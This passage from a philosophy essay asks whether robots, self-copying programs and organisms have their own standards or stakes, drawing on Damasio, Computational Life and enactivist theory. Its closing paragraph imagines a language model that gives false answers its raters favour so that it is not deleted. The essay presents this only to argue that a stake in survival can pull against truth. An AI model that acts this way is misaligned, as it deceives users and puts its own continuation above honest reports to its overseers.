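The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio want to fix this with physical robots. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes their 2019 proposal to build robots that can sense threats to their own existence. Such a robot would have to keep its internal conditions within safe limits, as an animal does, and Man and Damasio think it would need an artificial equivalent of feelings to guide it. HSE University's *What Can Make Robots More Human-like?* reports a lecture in which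 Damasio connected this idea with soft robotics, because robots must become vulnerable to resemble people. For example, a soft skin with sensors could tear and register the tear.

This was a proposal and did not report a working machine. A robot that sensed damage would have information about its skin, but the damage would not necessarily be bad for the robot. If its makers can load a copy of its software into another body, a tear in the skin may threaten only a piece of equipment. A rabbit can't be moved to another body, so damage to its body harms the rabbit itself.

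### Programs that copy themselves

Man and Damasio would have designed their robot's needs. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, left even more to chance by filling a computer with random programs and giving them no task at all. Their main experiments used 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programming language had only ten instructions, which moved two pointers, added or subtracted 1, copied a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or controlled loops. A byte can have 256 values, so most of the bytes did nothing. Each round, or epoch, worked like this:

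1. The software paired the programs at random.
2. It joined each pair into a single string of 128 bytes and ran it. Since the instructions were part of the string, a program could overwrite itself or its partner.
3. It stopped after a fixed limit if the program hadn't already ended, cut the string in half and put both halves back.

No program earned a reward or extra running time for any particular behavior. Even so, programs that copied themselves took over in about 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected this through compression, since a collection full of copies compresses much better than a random one. In one run they traced in detail, the first self-copying program appeared after about 2,350 epochs. It couldn't handle zeros, which then spread through the collection, and a new family of self-copying programs took over.

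Self-copying programs were probably not present at the start of most of these runs. When the researchers stopped 1,000 runs after 128 epochs, they found only three takeovers, compared with 22% when they had added one handwritten self-copying program at the beginning. About half the runs still ended in a takeover without random mutations and with a fixed sequence of pairings. The outcome did depend on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest self-copying program the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and none appeared by itself even after billions of executions.

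Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that included two of the original researchers, cast doubt on this. The team developed a more direct test, which runs a program five times in a row beside random bytes and checks how much of it survives. They then compared the original process with generating programs at random.

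| Source of the programs | Average number tested before one copied itself |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interacting programs wrote shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

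The value 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long. Two pointers that far apart start at the same place in the two programs, so copying can begin without lining them up. With this mixture, random generation needed only about a fiftieth as many programs as interaction did. Changing one byte in 200 at a time, with the same mixture, also needed fewer programs than interaction, at 1.9 million. A takeover still required interaction, because a program that never meets another has nowhere to copy itself.

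These experiments are a good example of a standard that no person chose. After a takeover, a copying loop is present because earlier versions of it made copies, so on a selected-effects theory its function is to copy. If a mutation breaks the loop, the program has failed to do what explains its existence. The researchers chose a language with a copying instruction, but they didn't make copying the test of success, and a run without copying didn't count as a failure. A program that copies itself but came straight from a random generator has no ancestors that made copies, so copying isn't yet its selected function.

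It is much less clear that anything is at stake for these programs. A self-copying program may be overwritten by the first program in a pair if it is the second, but it cannot detect or avoid this. Nor does it maintain itself. The computer's memory preserves its 64 bytes, and copying produces more programs of the same kind without repairing the original. Even a candle flame does more to maintain itself. The experiments therefore suggest that a program can have a selected function without having anything to lose.

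### Whose set point is it?

In a homeostatic simulation, a programmer chooses the set point. If she changes the ideal blood sugar from 5 to 50, the agent will get the most reward by reaching 50, and nothing else will go wrong. An animal's set point can be mistaken because its body works only within a certain range. If its brain aimed for ten times its normal blood sugar, the animal would probably die. Keramati and Gutkin's theory explains why seeking rewards serves the set point, but it takes the set point as given.

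A physical robot falls somewhere in between. Suppose a delivery robot must turn back when its battery reaches 10% to get to its charger. If an engineer sets the limit at 1%, the robot will run out of power on the way, whatever she prefers. But an empty battery is a success if she is testing how the robot shuts down.

The engineer's choice of goal doesn't settle whether the robot's standard is its own, since natural selection gave people their body temperature and it is still theirs. A better reason to deny that the standard is the robot's own is that the robot does so little to keep itself in existence. A factory made its wheels, and technicians replace them when they wear out, so it doesn't meet Mossio and colleagues' second condition. A flat battery doesn't destroy it either, and it may work as well as ever when someone charges it a month later. Some bacteria can also shut down for years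 as spores, but they have to build the spores themselves. A robot that made its own parts and found its own energy long after its owner had gone would be a much stronger candidate for having its own standard, even though someone had built the first version for a purpose.

Krzanowski complained in 2025 that nobody had explained how a complex organisation could produce its own standards. Organisational theorists believe they have explained how organisms do this. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, a recent discussion of their approach, describes it as an attempt to ground natural purposes in the way living systems maintain and determine themselves, and connects it with Kant's description of an organism as an "organised and self-organising being".

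Others doubt that this yields purposes. Maturana and Varela originally described living systems as purposeless, though Varela later changed his mind. *Living systems* criticises Di Paolo's school, the enactivists, for bringing purposes and evaluations into their account of such systems. Searle's objection to natural functions applies here too. A bacterium will cease to exist unless it finds food, but so will a hurricane unless it stays over warm water. To conclude that either has failed, we apparently have to add that it was supposed to continue.

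Di Paolo can reply that a bacterium, unlike a hurricane, has machinery that tends to keep it alive and exists only because it does so. This is a good reason to say that the bacterium can succeed or fail, but a weaker reason to say that failing is bad for it, if "bad" means something the bacterium could mind. People who argue from stakes often move from the first claim to the second without saying so. Haugeland and Smith were talking about caring, which a bacterium probably doesn't do.

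Froese and Taguchi (2019), in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, agree with the enactivists that things are meaningful to living beings because those beings could cease to exist. But if physical processes completely determine how a bacterium swims, the fact that sugar is good for it seems to make no difference to where it goes. The same would be true of a robot, however vulnerable its makers made it. Froese and Taguchi think meaning can make a difference only if nature is not fully determined, though they don't claim that indeterminacy would be enough. They suggest that the mathematics of quantum physics might help to describe living things.

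In a published report on *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, one referee wasn't sure that meaning requires indeterminacy. A machine could use quantum randomness in its decisions without understanding what they meant. And a person who couldn't have acted differently might still know exactly why she acted as she did.

The referee's doubts seem justified with respect to standards, because a standard can apply without causing anything. The rules of chess exert no force on the pieces, yet they determine whether a position is checkmate. Froese and Taguchi's worry is more serious for anyone who says that an animal acts as it does *because* something matters to it. They would have to explain how its mattering has any effect beyond that of the animal's chemistry.

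### Survival or truth?

Even if survival can be a standard, it is a different standard from truth. Suppose one in 20 rustles a rabbit hears comes from a fox. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, and staying when there is a fox does as much harm as losing 1,000. Running every time loses the rabbit 1 unit per rustle, while staying every time loses it the equivalent of 50 on average. A rabbit that treats every rustle as a fox will do far better than one that always stays, although it will be wrong 95% of the time.

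The rabbit's alarm signal can still be about foxes, since on Millikan's theory a signal can have a function it rarely performs. But accuracy helps an animal survive only where mistakes would seriously harm it, and an animal may do better with a crude alarm than with a more accurate one that takes longer.

Organisms are also built to do more than survive. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies. If survival were the only standard, it would have done better to stay at sea. Its behaviour makes sense as a way of producing young salmon, so a theory based on self-maintenance has to look beyond the individual fish. It then becomes harder to say whom a failure is bad for, since a salmon that fails to reach the spawning ground may live a little longer.

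People's standards of accuracy have moved even further from their survival. A historian's survival doesn't depend on getting the date of a battle right. Perhaps, as Haugeland would say, she can care about the date only because she is a living creature that already cares about some things. But whether her date is right depends on when the battle took place. If captors threatened her life, a wrong date would be no more wrong, and she might be tempted to give whatever date they preferred.

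A language model's continued existence could also depend on giving false answers. Suppose a company permanently deletes any model whose approval ratings fall below a certain level, and a model can detect that its ratings are falling and change its answers to prevent this. That model would have something closer to a stake in its answers than any ordinary chatbot has. But if its raters all believed that Kraków was the capital of Poland, answering "Kraków" would help keep it in existence, and the true answer, "Warsaw", would bring it closer to deletion.
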